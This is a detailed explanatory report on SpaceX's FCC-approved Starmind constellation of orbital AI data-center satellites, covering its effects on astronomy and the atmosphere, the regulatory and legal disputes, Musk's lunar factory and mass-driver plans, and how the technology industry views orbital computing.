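In a 4 March comment quoted by DarkSky and the other petitioners, NASA said SpaceX had given "minimal details" on how many satellites would re-enter the atmosphere and how many it would dispose of by raising them above 2,000 kilometers. NASA said it was unclear whether the plans were "scalable and sustainable". SpaceX promised to share its schedules and orbits with NASA and to test satellites at low altitude before raising them.

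The FCC postponed its decision on alternatives to re-entry. It also requires a report every six months on how many satellites SpaceX has launched and removed from service. In July, new FCC (2026) rules required all satellite operators to share their satellites' location data.

The FCC's power over collisions is in dispute. In February, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on a House committee told Carr that Congress had never given the agency authority over space safety or debris, Aerospace America reported. Other agencies license launches and re-entries, but if the two lawmakers are right, no agency has clear authority over collisions between working satellites.

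### Telescopes and the night sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. In a very dark place, people can see stars down to about magnitude 6. SpaceX aims to keep each satellite fainter than magnitude 7, or "barely visible even in the darkest skies". The Center for Space Environmentalism left out "barely" when it quoted this phrase, which made the admission sound worse.

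SpaceX may struggle to meet its goal. AI1's panels and radiators have about seven times the area of a Starlink V2 mini's solar panels. With the same materials and angles, AI1 would reflect about seven times as much light and be two magnitudes brighter. SpaceX is testing ways to shade its satellites and turn reflective surfaces away from Earth.

Even satellites that faint would be a problem for telescopes because there would be so many. At 700 to 1,000 kilometers, a satellite is above the horizon for 5% to 7% of the Earth's surface, so an average place would have nearly 60,000 in its sky at any time. If all of these were sunlit and at magnitude 7, their combined light would equal that of Venus at its brightest, or about a fifth of the natural glow of a dark sky. The real figure would be lower because many would be in the Earth's shadow at night.

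Two studies, which critics cited to the FCC, indicate how many images could suffer:

- Mróz and colleagues (2022) examined images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California. The share of twilight images with a Starlink trail rose from 0.5% in late 2019 to 18% in August 2021, when Starlink had fewer than 2,000 satellites. Each trail covered less than 0.1% of an image, so little data was lost.
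- Borlaff, Marcum and Howell (2025) simulated about 560,000 satellites, roughly half of what the FCC has now approved for SpaceX alone. At least a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's images would have trails, as would more than 96% of the images from three other space telescopes. One of them, China's planned Xuntian, would have about 92 trails per image.

Astronomers can usually work around one satellite trail in an image, but 92 could ruin it. Twilight images are important for finding asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction. At low latitudes, satellites in dawn-dusk orbits at 1,000 kilometers would be visible throughout twilight, for about two hours after sunset and before sunrise.

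The satellites could also affect radio and infrared telescopes. The American Astronomical Society worried about stray signals from the Ka-band radios, and SpaceX answered convincingly that the radios would rarely be on. But satellite electronics also leak radio waves. Bassa and colleagues (2024) found that second-generation Starlink satellites leaked up to 32 times as strongly as the first generation, and AI1 would carry far more powerful electronics. Its radiators would also glow in infrared, and SpaceX acknowledges that there are no widely accepted limits on this glow.

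The conditions that news outlets reported from the November order don't include a brightness limit. SpaceX argues that the FCC has no jurisdiction to set one. When the agency approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites in January, it found SpaceX's cooperation with NASA and the National Science Foundation sufficient, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves 7,500 More Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. In July it approved a test satellite with a giant mirror to light the ground at night. Randolph (2026) concluded in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that this ruling left nobody responsible for light pollution from satellites.

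After the November decision, the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" (Grossman, 2026, *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites*).

### What 550 re-entries a day would do to the air

SpaceX has not published a lifetime for AI1. DarkSky assumed five years, which is about how long Starlink satellites last:

- 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000 re-entries a year
- 200,000 ÷ 365 = about 550 a day, or one every two and a half minutes

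A ten-year life would halve these figures. The FCC's usual safety limit allows each re-entry a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting someone on the ground. If every satellite only just met the limit, 200,000 re-entries a year would injure or kill about 20 people, so SpaceX has to stay well below it.

Most of a satellite burns up, and its aluminum turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide. These can drift down into the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of the oxide, or 12% of its weight. Applied to AI1, at 1.7 to 2.1 tons:

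- Satellites burning up: 200,000 × 1.7 to 2.1 tons = 340,000 to 420,000 tons a year
- Aluminum oxide: 12% of that = about 41,000 to 50,000 tons a year

Maloney and colleagues (2025), cited by the Center for Space Environmentalism, modeled the effect of 10,000 tons a year. In their model, temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere changed by up to 1.5°C, and the winds that circle Antarctica in winter, which affect the size of the ozone hole, weakened by as much as 10%. The overall effect on the Earth's heat balance was small.

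Starmind could therefore produce four or five times as much aluminum oxide as the researchers modeled. The effects might not grow in proportion, and AI1 may contain less aluminum than an ordinary satellite. But the figures are large enough to justify a study before SpaceX launches hundreds of thousands of satellites.

SpaceX pointed the FCC to two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of re-entries negligible compared with other human activities. The FCC relied on these studies when it approved 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022, but they are weak support for a constellation more than 130 times as large. SpaceX also said it would start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure the effects and adjust. That is sensible, but the reported conditions do not set a pollution level at which SpaceX would have to stop.

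Raising old satellites above 2,000 kilometers would keep their metal out of the air. But they would stay there for thousands of years, and 200,000 more would join them every year.

Rockets add soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere. SpaceX cited a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, that launches "presently" have a small effect on ozone, much less than 0.1%. That finding covered launch rates at the time. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year at 58 per flight would take about 3,400 Starship flights, roughly ten times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Maloney and colleagues (2022) found that a tenfold increase in soot from kerosene rockets would warm parts of the stratosphere by 0.5 to 2°C. Starship burns methane, which should produce less soot, but few measurements exist.

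SpaceX also argues that orbit is the greener choice, but it did not publish a calculation comparing the power, land and water saved on the ground with the damage from launches and re-entries.

### Why there was no environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Since 1986, the FCC has presumed that satellite licenses have no significant effect, though opponents could ask for a review in unusual cases (Pirate Wires). In a March filing, PEER argued that NEPA should apply to Starmind (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026, *Comment*). In July, PEER, DarkSky and Environment America asked the FCC to pause all orbital data-center licenses and study them together, because rivals had applied for about 160,000 more satellites.

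On 30 September, eight weeks before it approved Starmind, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). SpaceX had supported the change. The exemption relies on a 2023 amendment to NEPA that excludes actions whose effects are "located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States".

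The word "entirely" is the weakest part of the argument, because Starships will leave soot over Texas and Florida, and metal from burned satellites will drift over the whole planet. SpaceX answers that the FAA already reviews the launches it licenses. That review covers much of the soot but not the metal, because the FAA does not license the burning up of satellites. The FCC has therefore left the largest atmospheric question, the effect of this metal, with no agency to review it.

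Tim Whitehouse, PEER's director, called the approval "reckless" in Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026). Jan Hasselman, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, accused the FCC of ignoring the law and hiding that with "a holiday filing"; the decision came the day before Thanksgiving.

### Approvals SpaceX still needs

SpaceX needs launch and re-entry licenses from the FAA, which has approved Starship launches from pad 39A at the Kennedy Space Center, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. By early 2026, federal environmental reviews covered at most 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, 44 from pad 39A and 76 from a nearby pad at Cape Canaveral:

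- Reviewed flights: 25 + 44 + 76 = 145 a year
- AI1 satellites: 145 × 58 = about 8,400 a year, or 1 gigawatt

That would be enough to start Starmind if Starship carried nothing else. Keeping a million satellites in orbit would take more than 20 times as many flights. The FAA therefore has more practical control over the constellation's size than the FCC has through its license, and opponents can object each time the number of flights increases.

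SpaceX also needs the United States to register its radio frequencies with the ITU and coordinate them with other countries. The ITU can deal with interference but has no power to limit brightness, debris or pollution. Other governments have little say, because Starmind will normally reach the ground through Starlink, which already has licenses in many countries.

### Can opponents overturn the decision?

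*Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that, as of 7 December, opponents in the United States and abroad were still looking for ways to overturn the license. No appeal or request for reconsideration appears to have become public by then.

The "DA" in the order's number, DA-26-1273, means that FCC staff made the decision on authority delegated by the commissioners. Opponents must therefore apparently ask the commissioners to review it before they can go to court. They have 30 days to do so, extended to 28 December because the thirtieth day is Christmas. DarkSky requested such a review of the mirror satellite's approval in August, according to SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval* (2026).

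The FCC can take years to rule on challenges to its approvals. Requests to reconsider its 2022 Starlink approval were still pending in January 2026, according to an FCC order. SpaceX can launch in the meantime because a request for review does not suspend a license.

The precedents favor SpaceX. DarkSky, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, and the television company DISH challenged the FCC's 2022 approval in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. DarkSky complained that the FCC had refused an environmental review. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected both challenges and ruled that the license was "lawful and reasonable", according to The Star's *US court rejects challenges to FCC approval of SpaceX satellites* (2024). In 2022 the same court had rejected a challenge by Viasat, partly because the risk of a collision with its satellite was too speculative. In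 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how they carry out NEPA reviews.

Opponents have a stronger case this time. The FCC used to presume that satellites do little harm, but it now says that NEPA does not apply to them. That is a question of what a law means, on which judges owe agencies less deference than on how thorough a study should be. The collision risk is also easier to show with a million satellites, and the research on aluminum is newer than the studies the FCC relied on in 2022. If opponents win, the FCC would probably have to carry out a review, and it could then approve the satellites again.

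## Why does Musk want to build AI satellites on the Moon?

Musk wants satellite factories on the Moon because he hopes eventually to add more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing a year, and he doubts that rockets from Earth could lift that much hardware. An electromagnetic track could launch satellites off the Moon without rocket fuel, using about as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces. Refining the metal for those satellites would take many times more electricity, and SpaceX would still have to ship the chips from Earth. Starship must refuel from another ship in orbit to land on the Moon, and by early December 2026 no Starship had done that or flown to the Moon.

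### From Mars to the Moon

Musk promised for more than a decade to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a catastrophe on Earth, and he used to dismiss the Moon as a distraction. Until recently, he talked of sending five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028, according to the SpacePolicyOnline article *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026).

On 2 February 2026, when Musk announced SpaceX's merger with xAI, he wrote that Starship and the orbital data centers could eventually lead to making satellites on the Moon and launching them from there, Scientific American reported. On 8 February he wrote on X that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought the company could build in less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for Mars.

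Two days later he told xAI's staff that the company needed a lunar factory and a giant catapult, according to Conger and Mac (2026) of the New York Times. He said he wanted to see the catapult "shooting AI satellites into deep space".

Musk's public reason for going to the Moon first was speed. He wrote that a ship can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, while the planets line up for a trip to Mars only every 26 months and the journey takes six months. Engineers who can try again in 10 days will learn much faster. This is a good argument, but it was just as good when Musk called the Moon a distraction, so something else probably changed too. Politicians in Washington wanted American astronauts on the Moon before Chinese ones, NASA was already paying SpaceX for a lander, and SpaceX was about to use its AI plans to sell shares.

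Mars remains the long-term goal. Musk said in February that SpaceX would start building a city there in about five to seven years. SpaceX's prospectus calls the Moon a "stepping stone" to Mars, but Musk expects ships to still leave for Mars directly from Earth because the Moon has little fuel. The Moon would therefore help mostly by giving SpaceX experience.

### When would SpaceX need the Moon?

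SpaceX told investors that a lunar presence "will enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". But Musk told xAI's staff that he expected SpaceX to launch 100 to 200 gigawatts a year from Earth, and perhaps eventually a terawatt, and that it would need the Moon only to go beyond that.

At SpaceX's target of 100 watts per kilogram, a terawatt of satellites weighs

1,000,000,000,000 watts ÷ 100 watts per kilogram = 10 billion kilograms, or 10 million tons.

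Musk said in August that Starship would "probably ultimately" carry that same tonnage each year. If he is right, SpaceX can reach a terawatt a year without building satellites on the Moon. SpaceX will also struggle to get a factory to the Moon if Starship falls short of that capacity.

The case for the Moon is stronger at the scale of Musk's pay package, part of which depends on 100 terawatts of computing a year outside the Earth. Launching that from the ground would take about 10 million Starship flights a year, carrying a billion tons of satellites. But even at one terawatt a year, satellites that lasted five years would add up to 5 terawatts, more than the average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity the whole world generates.

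### How a mass driver works

The catapult is a mass driver, a long track lined with electromagnets. In the usual design:

1. Robots clamp a folded satellite to a carrier that floats above the track on magnets.
2. Coils along the track switch on one after another, pulling the carrier forward faster and faster.
3. At 2.38 kilometers per second, the Moon's escape speed, the carrier lets go of the satellite. It then brakes and returns for the next one.
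4. The satellite coasts away. The Moon's gravity slows it but cannot pull it back, and there is no air to slow it further.

On Earth, the same satellite would have to leave the track at more than 11 kilometers per second, and the air would destroy it.

The energy needed is the satellite's kinetic energy:

- Per kilogram: ½ × (2,380 meters per second)² = 2.8 million joules
- For 10 billion kilograms: 2.8 × 10¹⁶ joules
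- Spread over a year of 31.6 million seconds: about 0.9 gigawatts

A real track would waste some of its electricity, but even at 50% efficiency it would need less than 2 gigawatts, about twice what SpaceX's Memphis data centers drew at the time of the IPO.

In *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026), Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, compared the device to a high-speed train. Lunar escape speed is 14 times the train speed record of 603 kilometers an hour, which a Japanese maglev set in 2015. In 2008, the US Navy fired a projectile from an experimental railgun at about 2.5 kilometers per second, slightly faster than lunar escape speed, but the projectile weighed only a few kilograms.

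The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the satellite can survive. The table assumes a 120-kilowatt satellite that weighs 1.2 tons, based on SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per ton.

| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Power at the end of the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 0.3 GW |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2.8 GW |
| 1,000 g | 290 m | 0.24 seconds | 28 GW |

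A satellite on a Falcon 9 has to withstand about 6 g, or six times the acceleration of gravity on Earth. Folded solar panels and radiators would probably need something like the 29-kilometer track, unless SpaceX made them much sturdier and therefore heavier. To launch a terawatt a year, the track would have to release one satellite roughly every four seconds.

Launching a satellite from the Moon at escape speed also gets it only into deep space. To enter low Earth orbit, it would have to slow down by about 3 kilometers per second, using rocket fuel or the drag of the upper atmosphere. Satellites that stayed about as far away as the Moon would avoid this, but a request and its answer would take about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip. That delay would be annoying in a conversation but wouldn't matter for an AI agent that works for an hour.

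### Fifty years of mass drivers

Musk's idea comes largely from the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who in the 1970s wanted to build large space settlements and solar power satellites from lunar material. In 1977, O'Neill and Henry Kolm of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with students to build the first prototype of a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher, which accelerated its carrier at about 33 g. A later version reached 1,800 g in the early 1980s. At that acceleration, a carrier would reach lunar escape speed in about 160 meters.

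O'Neill planned to launch small loads of lunar soil from a track on the Moon and refine them in orbit, where factories get sunlight around the clock. Soil can withstand an acceleration of 1,800 g, so the track can be short. Musk wants to launch finished satellites, which requires a factory on the Moon and a much longer track. But SpaceX wouldn't have to launch the large part of the soil that it can't use.

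### What is harder than the launch

SpaceX plans to extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from the Moon's surface layer of dust and broken rock, and to bring chips and some other materials from Earth. Matthews told Gerut that minerals on the Moon occur in about the same proportions as on Earth, which is roughly true of silicon and aluminum. But miners on Earth get aluminum from ores such as bauxite, in which water and weather have concentrated the metal over millions of years, and the Moon has no bauxite. It also has very little carbon, hydrogen or nitrogen, so SpaceX would have to import any plastics, carbon-fiber radiators or ammonia coolant.

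Refining takes much more energy than launching. Smelting a kilogram of aluminum on Earth uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, or 50 million joules, which is 18 times what the mass driver needs to throw it off the Moon. If every kilogram of the satellites took that much:

10 billion kilograms × 50 million joules ÷ 31.6 million seconds = about 16 gigawatts.

Silicon pure enough for solar cells takes more than aluminum does. The factory would also have to keep running, or at least keep its furnaces from freezing solid, through a night that lasts two weeks. Running the refinery and the track through the night on batteries would take

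17 gigawatts × 354 hours = about 6,000 gigawatt-hours.

At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, those batteries would weigh 30 million tons, equal to three years' output of satellites. Jim Cantrell, who was SpaceX's first vice president of business development and now runs the rocket company Phantom Space, concluded that "you're going to have to somehow have nuclear power there". NASA said in 2025 that it wanted a 100-kilowatt reactor ready to launch by 2030, and the factory would need 170,000 of them. SpaceX could instead build on ridges near the south pole, which are small but sunlit for most of the year, or build a factory twice the size and leave it idle at night.

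A working factory could power itself with the solar panels it makes. Less than 4% of a year's production would supply all 17 gigawatts on average, even though the panels would be in darkness half the time. So the power problem is worst at the beginning, when every panel, furnace and robot has to come from Earth.

Researchers have made some progress on lunar solar cells. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made cells from imitation lunar soil. It melted the soil and passed a current through it to separate out iron, silicon, aluminum and oxygen. In 2025, Felix Lang of the University of Potsdam and colleagues melted imitation soil into glass and coated it with perovskite, a light-absorbing material that would come from Earth. Their cells turned about 10% of sunlight into electricity. A kilogram of perovskite ingredients could cover about 400 square meters,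 so nearly all of a panel's weight could come from the Moon. Both groups worked with small samples in laboratories on Earth.

Nobody is proposing to make AI chips on the Moon soon. A chip factory needs huge amounts of pure water and hundreds of chemicals, and SpaceX has not yet built Terafab, its first chip factory on Earth.

SpaceX plans to use robots for labor. Cantrell expects them to be Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots, which in his view need only electricity and "a little bit of lubrication in the joints". They will probably need more than that because, as Matthews explains, lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, so it clings to solar panels and wears out moving parts, and one side of a machine can be above the boiling point of water while the other is at −300°F. People on Earth could take over when a robot got stuck, because the radio delay to the Moon is short, whereas the delay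 to Mars can exceed 20 minutes each way.

*Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's S-1 also describes a possible business in mining and exporting lunar minerals. The company estimates that the Moon has more than a million tons of "rare materials" useful for quantum computers and nuclear energy. This very likely refers to helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors. No fusion power plants exist yet to use it, and it makes up only a few billionths of lunar soil.

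### How much would SpaceX still have to ship?

A Starship reaches Earth orbit with nearly empty tanks, so it has to take on fuel brought up by other Starships before going on to the Moon. Estimates of the launches needed for one landing range from Musk's six or eight to as many as 22, from Charlie Precourt of NASA's safety advisory panel (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). Nobody has yet transferred fuel in orbit on that scale. In November, the number of flights was still unknown, and SpaceX planned to refuel the ship in two different orbits (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need to get*).

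These estimates limit what SpaceX can afford to import. Suppose a Starship can carry 100 tons either to low Earth orbit, in one launch, or to the Moon's surface, in 6 to 22. A lunar factory then saves launches only if the share of each satellite that comes from Earth is below

- 1 ÷ 6 = 17%, at Musk's lower figure
- 1 ÷ 22 = 5%, at Precourt's.

Nvidia's space computer is supposed to weigh about half a ton, or roughly 30% of a 160-kilowatt satellite at SpaceX's target weight. Shipping whole computers to the Moon would therefore take more launches than building the satellites on Earth. To save launches, SpaceX would have to ship little more than bare chips and make the frames, circuit boards and cooling plates on the Moon. These estimates are based on a crewed lander, which has to take off again, so a one-way cargo ship may need less fuel. But the calculation leaves out the factory, and NASA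 expects the cargo versions of its landers to carry only about 15 tons.

### Where lunar Starship stands

NASA chose Starship in 2021 to land astronauts for its Artemis program, under a $2.9 billion contract that aimed for 2024. It later hired Blue Origin to build a second lander, and Creech, in *NASA’S Human Landing System*, sets out the current plan. (Steve Creech manages the lander program.)

| Mission | NASA's target |
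|---|---|
| Artemis III: astronauts practice docking with test versions of both landers in Earth orbit | 2027 |
| Uncrewed Moon landings by both companies | before astronauts use the landers |
| Artemis IV: first crewed landing since 1972 | early 2028 |
| Artemis V: second crewed landing | late 2028 |
| A cargo Starship delivers a Japanese rover | fiscal year 2032 at the earliest |

NASA will not decide which lander Artemis IV will use until tests show an obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

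The early 2028 date looks doubtful for Starship. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* cites internal SpaceX documents, leaked in November 2025, that put the company's first crewed landing no earlier than September 2028. SpaceX caught its first Starship upper stage in November 2026, but it still has to refuel one in orbit and land one on the Moon without a crew. The spacesuits could be even later. NASA's inspector general thinks they may not be ready until 2031, while their maker, Axiom, says 2028, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*.

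NASA also wants a permanent base on the Moon, and could end up paying for some of what a factory needs. On 7 November it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of cargo deliveries to the Moon. It plans to build up power, transport and communications there between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base livable after that. But the base would house a few astronauts, and its power supply would be tiny compared with the 17 gigawatts a terawatt-scale factory would need.

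Musk's "less than 10 years" is for the city. He attached no date to the factory or the mass driver in his February remarks.

### What people in the industry think

After describing the robots and the launcher on the August earnings call, Musk told investors, "I know this sounds totally nuts." Cantrell called the plan "pure insanity" but predicted that Musk would carry it out. Cantrell thinks lunar manufacturing is feasible and would be "immensely profitable", but he isn't sure he will live to see it. Ryan Westerdahl, another former SpaceX engineer, who runs the satellite company Turion Space, said Musk is "usually off by a few years". Westerdahl sees data-center satellites and helium-3 as the two main commercial reasons to go to the Moon.

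Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, a broker of private-company shares, said the Moon was "much more palatable" for investors than Mars and considered the science sound, but he called the plan very speculative. The four people Gerut interviewed are informed but sympathetic. Three of them used to work at SpaceX and now run space companies that would gain from more activity on the Moon. None of the four gave a cost for the factory.

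For now, SpaceX's shareholders are paying mainly for Starship. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the Space segment, which covers Starship and the lunar plans, lost $542 million in the second quarter. SpaceX needs Starship for Starlink and Starmind anyway, so the lunar plan has probably added little to its costs so far, though it would add more once SpaceX started shipping furnaces to the Moon.

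## Who in the technology industry backs orbital data centers, and who doubts them?

Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, all expect AI data centers in orbit. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called the idea ridiculous in February 2026, said it would make sense someday. They disagree mostly about when this will happen, and nearly all of them stand to gain or lose financially from it. Google has launched a test satellite, and Blue Origin and the startup Starcloud want to launch about 140,000 satellites between them. But no customer appears to have committed money to data-center-scale computing in orbit. Anthropic has only expressed interest, and Google is paying for chips on the ground and for its own experiments.

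### Can it work?

Hardly anyone in the industry says physics rules out computing in orbit. Google's researchers concluded in November 2025 that neither physics nor "insurmountable economic barriers" stood in the way, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025). They listed heat, fast links to the ground and reliability as the problems still to solve. Deutsche Bank wrote in January that the challenges were more about engineering than physics, Fortune (2026) reported.

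Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that "space computing, the final frontier" had arrived. He also said that Nvidia and its partners still had to solve cooling, because in space "there's just radiation", according to The Jerusalem Post. Nvidia has invested in Starcloud, but it sells chips for use on the ground as well as in orbit, so Huang can back orbital computing without Nvidia's business depending on it.

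At Davos in January, Musk said a satellite could cool itself by pointing its radiator away from the Sun, toward space at 3 kelvins. The Next Web objected that the cold of space doesn't help if the radiators weigh more than the servers. Comparing those weights is the right test, and AI1 might fail it, because its radiators could weigh from 0.2 to 1.1 tons and Nvidia's space computer could weigh about half a ton.

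The satellite analyst Glenn Canales is more doubtful about scale, and in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026) expects "a pilot fleet at most" because of limits on launches, cooling and chip life. Canales discloses having worked at Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application. The briefing also reports that the FCC required no bond. SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by 2033 to meet its first deadline, so it could stop at a pilot fleet without forfeiting anything to the FCC.

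### Can it pay?

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February that orbital computing was "just not economical". He cited the cost of launching a payload "today" and said there were not enough rockets "yet" for a million satellites, according to FOX Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. The 2026 cost estimates support him about the present, but Starship is supposed to change both launch prices and the number of rockets. Amazon also has reasons to want SpaceX to fail, because it rents out computers on the ground, competes with Starlink and opposed Starmind at the FCC.

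Backers give two kinds of reasons why orbital data centers could be profitable. Philip Johnston of Starcloud emphasizes resources, telling O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, that data centers in orbit would have enormous amounts of solar energy and need no fresh water for cooling. In its prospectus, SpaceX emphasizes its own rockets and its experience with satellites. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) adds the condition "if engineering challenges can be overcome".

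The Next Web argued in April that every approach that keeps servers on Earth was attracting more capital than orbit. That is true of data centers as a whole, on which the industry spent about $580 billion in 2025, but less true of startups. One of The Next Web's examples was Valar Atomics, a small-reactor startup that raised $450 million at a $2 billion valuation. By August, the orbital data-center startup Starcloud had raised $420 million in 2026 and reached a higher valuation than Valar's.

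### When?

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | February 2026 | orbit is the cheapest place for AI within 2 to 3 years | sells shares, launches and computing |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | November 2025 | a normal way to build data centers in "a decade or so" | funds its own satellites; bought SpaceX shares in 2015 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | "someday", but not at scale this decade | competes with SpaceX for customers and investors |
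| Jeff Bezos, Blue Origin and Amazon | October 2025 | cheaper than the ground "in the next couple of decades" | owns a rocket company with its own satellite plan |

Pichai made his forecast in a Fox News interview, which Quartz (2026) quoted. ISS Tracker's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google* reports that Bezos made his at a conference in Italy. Pichai's view is closer to Altman's than to Musk's, although the press usually counts Pichai as a backer and Altman as an opponent.

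Altman's doubts are fairly recent. In 2025, he speculated publicly about putting data centers in space, according to Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing*. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had also considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space for that purpose. GeekWire suggested that he may have shelved the idea partly because OpenAI needed to concentrate on ChatGPT.

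In July 2026, Altman wrote on X that Musk was selling public investors on "short-term space datacenters", and Musk replied, "We start flying them next year" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). Both could turn out to be right, because Musk's reply was about the first launch and Altman's prediction in February was about scale.

SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026). Suppose it reached a full gigawatt by the end of 2029. Data centers outside China already had a capacity of about 89 gigawatts in 2026, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, so

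1 ÷ 89 = about 1%.

Few people would call that "at scale", and it would still be a remarkable achievement for SpaceX.

A disagreement about timing is still serious for anyone buying the shares. Pichai's forecast points to about 2035, seven years after the early end of Musk's range. SemiAnalysis assumed that investors would want a 15% yearly return from orbital computing. At that rate, a dollar of profit that arrives seven years late is worth

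$1 ÷ 1.15⁷ = $0.38.

None of these four men appears to have publicly reversed his position between April and December 2026. But in May, Google and SpaceX discussed working together on orbital data centers, Quartz reported, and Anthropic declared its interest.

Several of the best-known supporters own rocket companies. Besides Musk and Bezos, they include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who took over the rocket maker Relativity Space in March 2025 and soon confirmed that orbital data centers were a reason. A large constellation would bring these owners years of launch orders, even if the computing earned little. That interest is a reason to discount their forecasts, but not to ignore them, because they know more than most people about what launches will cost. Forethought has no comparable stake, and its cost forecast is also fairly optimistic.

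### What companies have done

| Company | Planned size | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to 1 million satellites | FCC approval in November; first satellite due in late 2027 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 satellites, 20 gigawatts | one satellite in orbit; the next due in January 2027 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | FCC application filed by April |
| Google | clusters of 81 satellites, as a research design | one prototype in orbit; a larger launch ordered |
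| Guoxing Aerospace and Zhejiang Lab, China | 2,800 satellites | first 12 launched in May 2025 |
| Kepler Communications | 10 satellites with small processors | in orbit and open to customers |

When the FCC approved Starmind, it said it was still reviewing other proposals for orbital data centers, as David reported. Those almost certainly include Blue Origin's and Starcloud's.

Google's prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher launched on 1 October on a SpaceX Falcon 9, along with dozens of other small satellites (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It is about the size of a refrigerator (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit, built it with Google.

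The satellite carries four of Google's TPUs. Google wants to see how they handle radiation, extreme temperatures and launch forces of up to 10 times gravity, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. Google had planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 and test the laser links between them. It launched the first early, but needs a second in orbit to test the links.

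Google announced on 19 November that it had ordered a launch for more Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). New Glenn can lift about 45 tons to low orbit, far more than another refrigerator-sized prototype would need, so Google very likely plans either many satellites or much bigger ones. Choosing Blue Origin also means Google doesn't rely entirely on SpaceX, which would compete with it in orbit.

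Starcloud has raised money quickly. In March it was worth $1.1 billion, and in August it raised another $250 million at $2.3 billion from investors including Nvidia and Cisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026). Its long-term plan is vastly larger than its funds. Deutsche Bank's estimate of $13,000 per kilowatt for AI1, without the computers, gives a rough idea:

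20 gigawatts × $13,000 per kilowatt = $260 billion.

The $420 million that Starcloud raised in 2026 is less than 0.2% of that.

Starcloud has also pushed back the planned launch of its second satellite from October 2026 to January 2027. The 450-kilogram satellite would be the company's first to do commercial work, according to *Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for a network of orbital data centers*. The 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3, its first satellite meant for heavy AI work on data from Earth, has to wait for Starship. Johnston thinks Starship could carry other companies' satellites by mid to late 2028. Starcloud therefore depends on SpaceX, its biggest competitor, for rockets, and is also buying laser links from it.

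Nvidia supplies most of the competitors. On 16 March it announced a Vera Rubin module for space, and NVIDIA (2026) named six companies that use its hardware for space missions, including Starcloud, Planet and Kepler. The module's GPU offers up to 25 times the AI computing of the H100 that Starcloud flew. Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia unveiled for Starmind on 1 December, may eventually fly on other companies' spacecraft too, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

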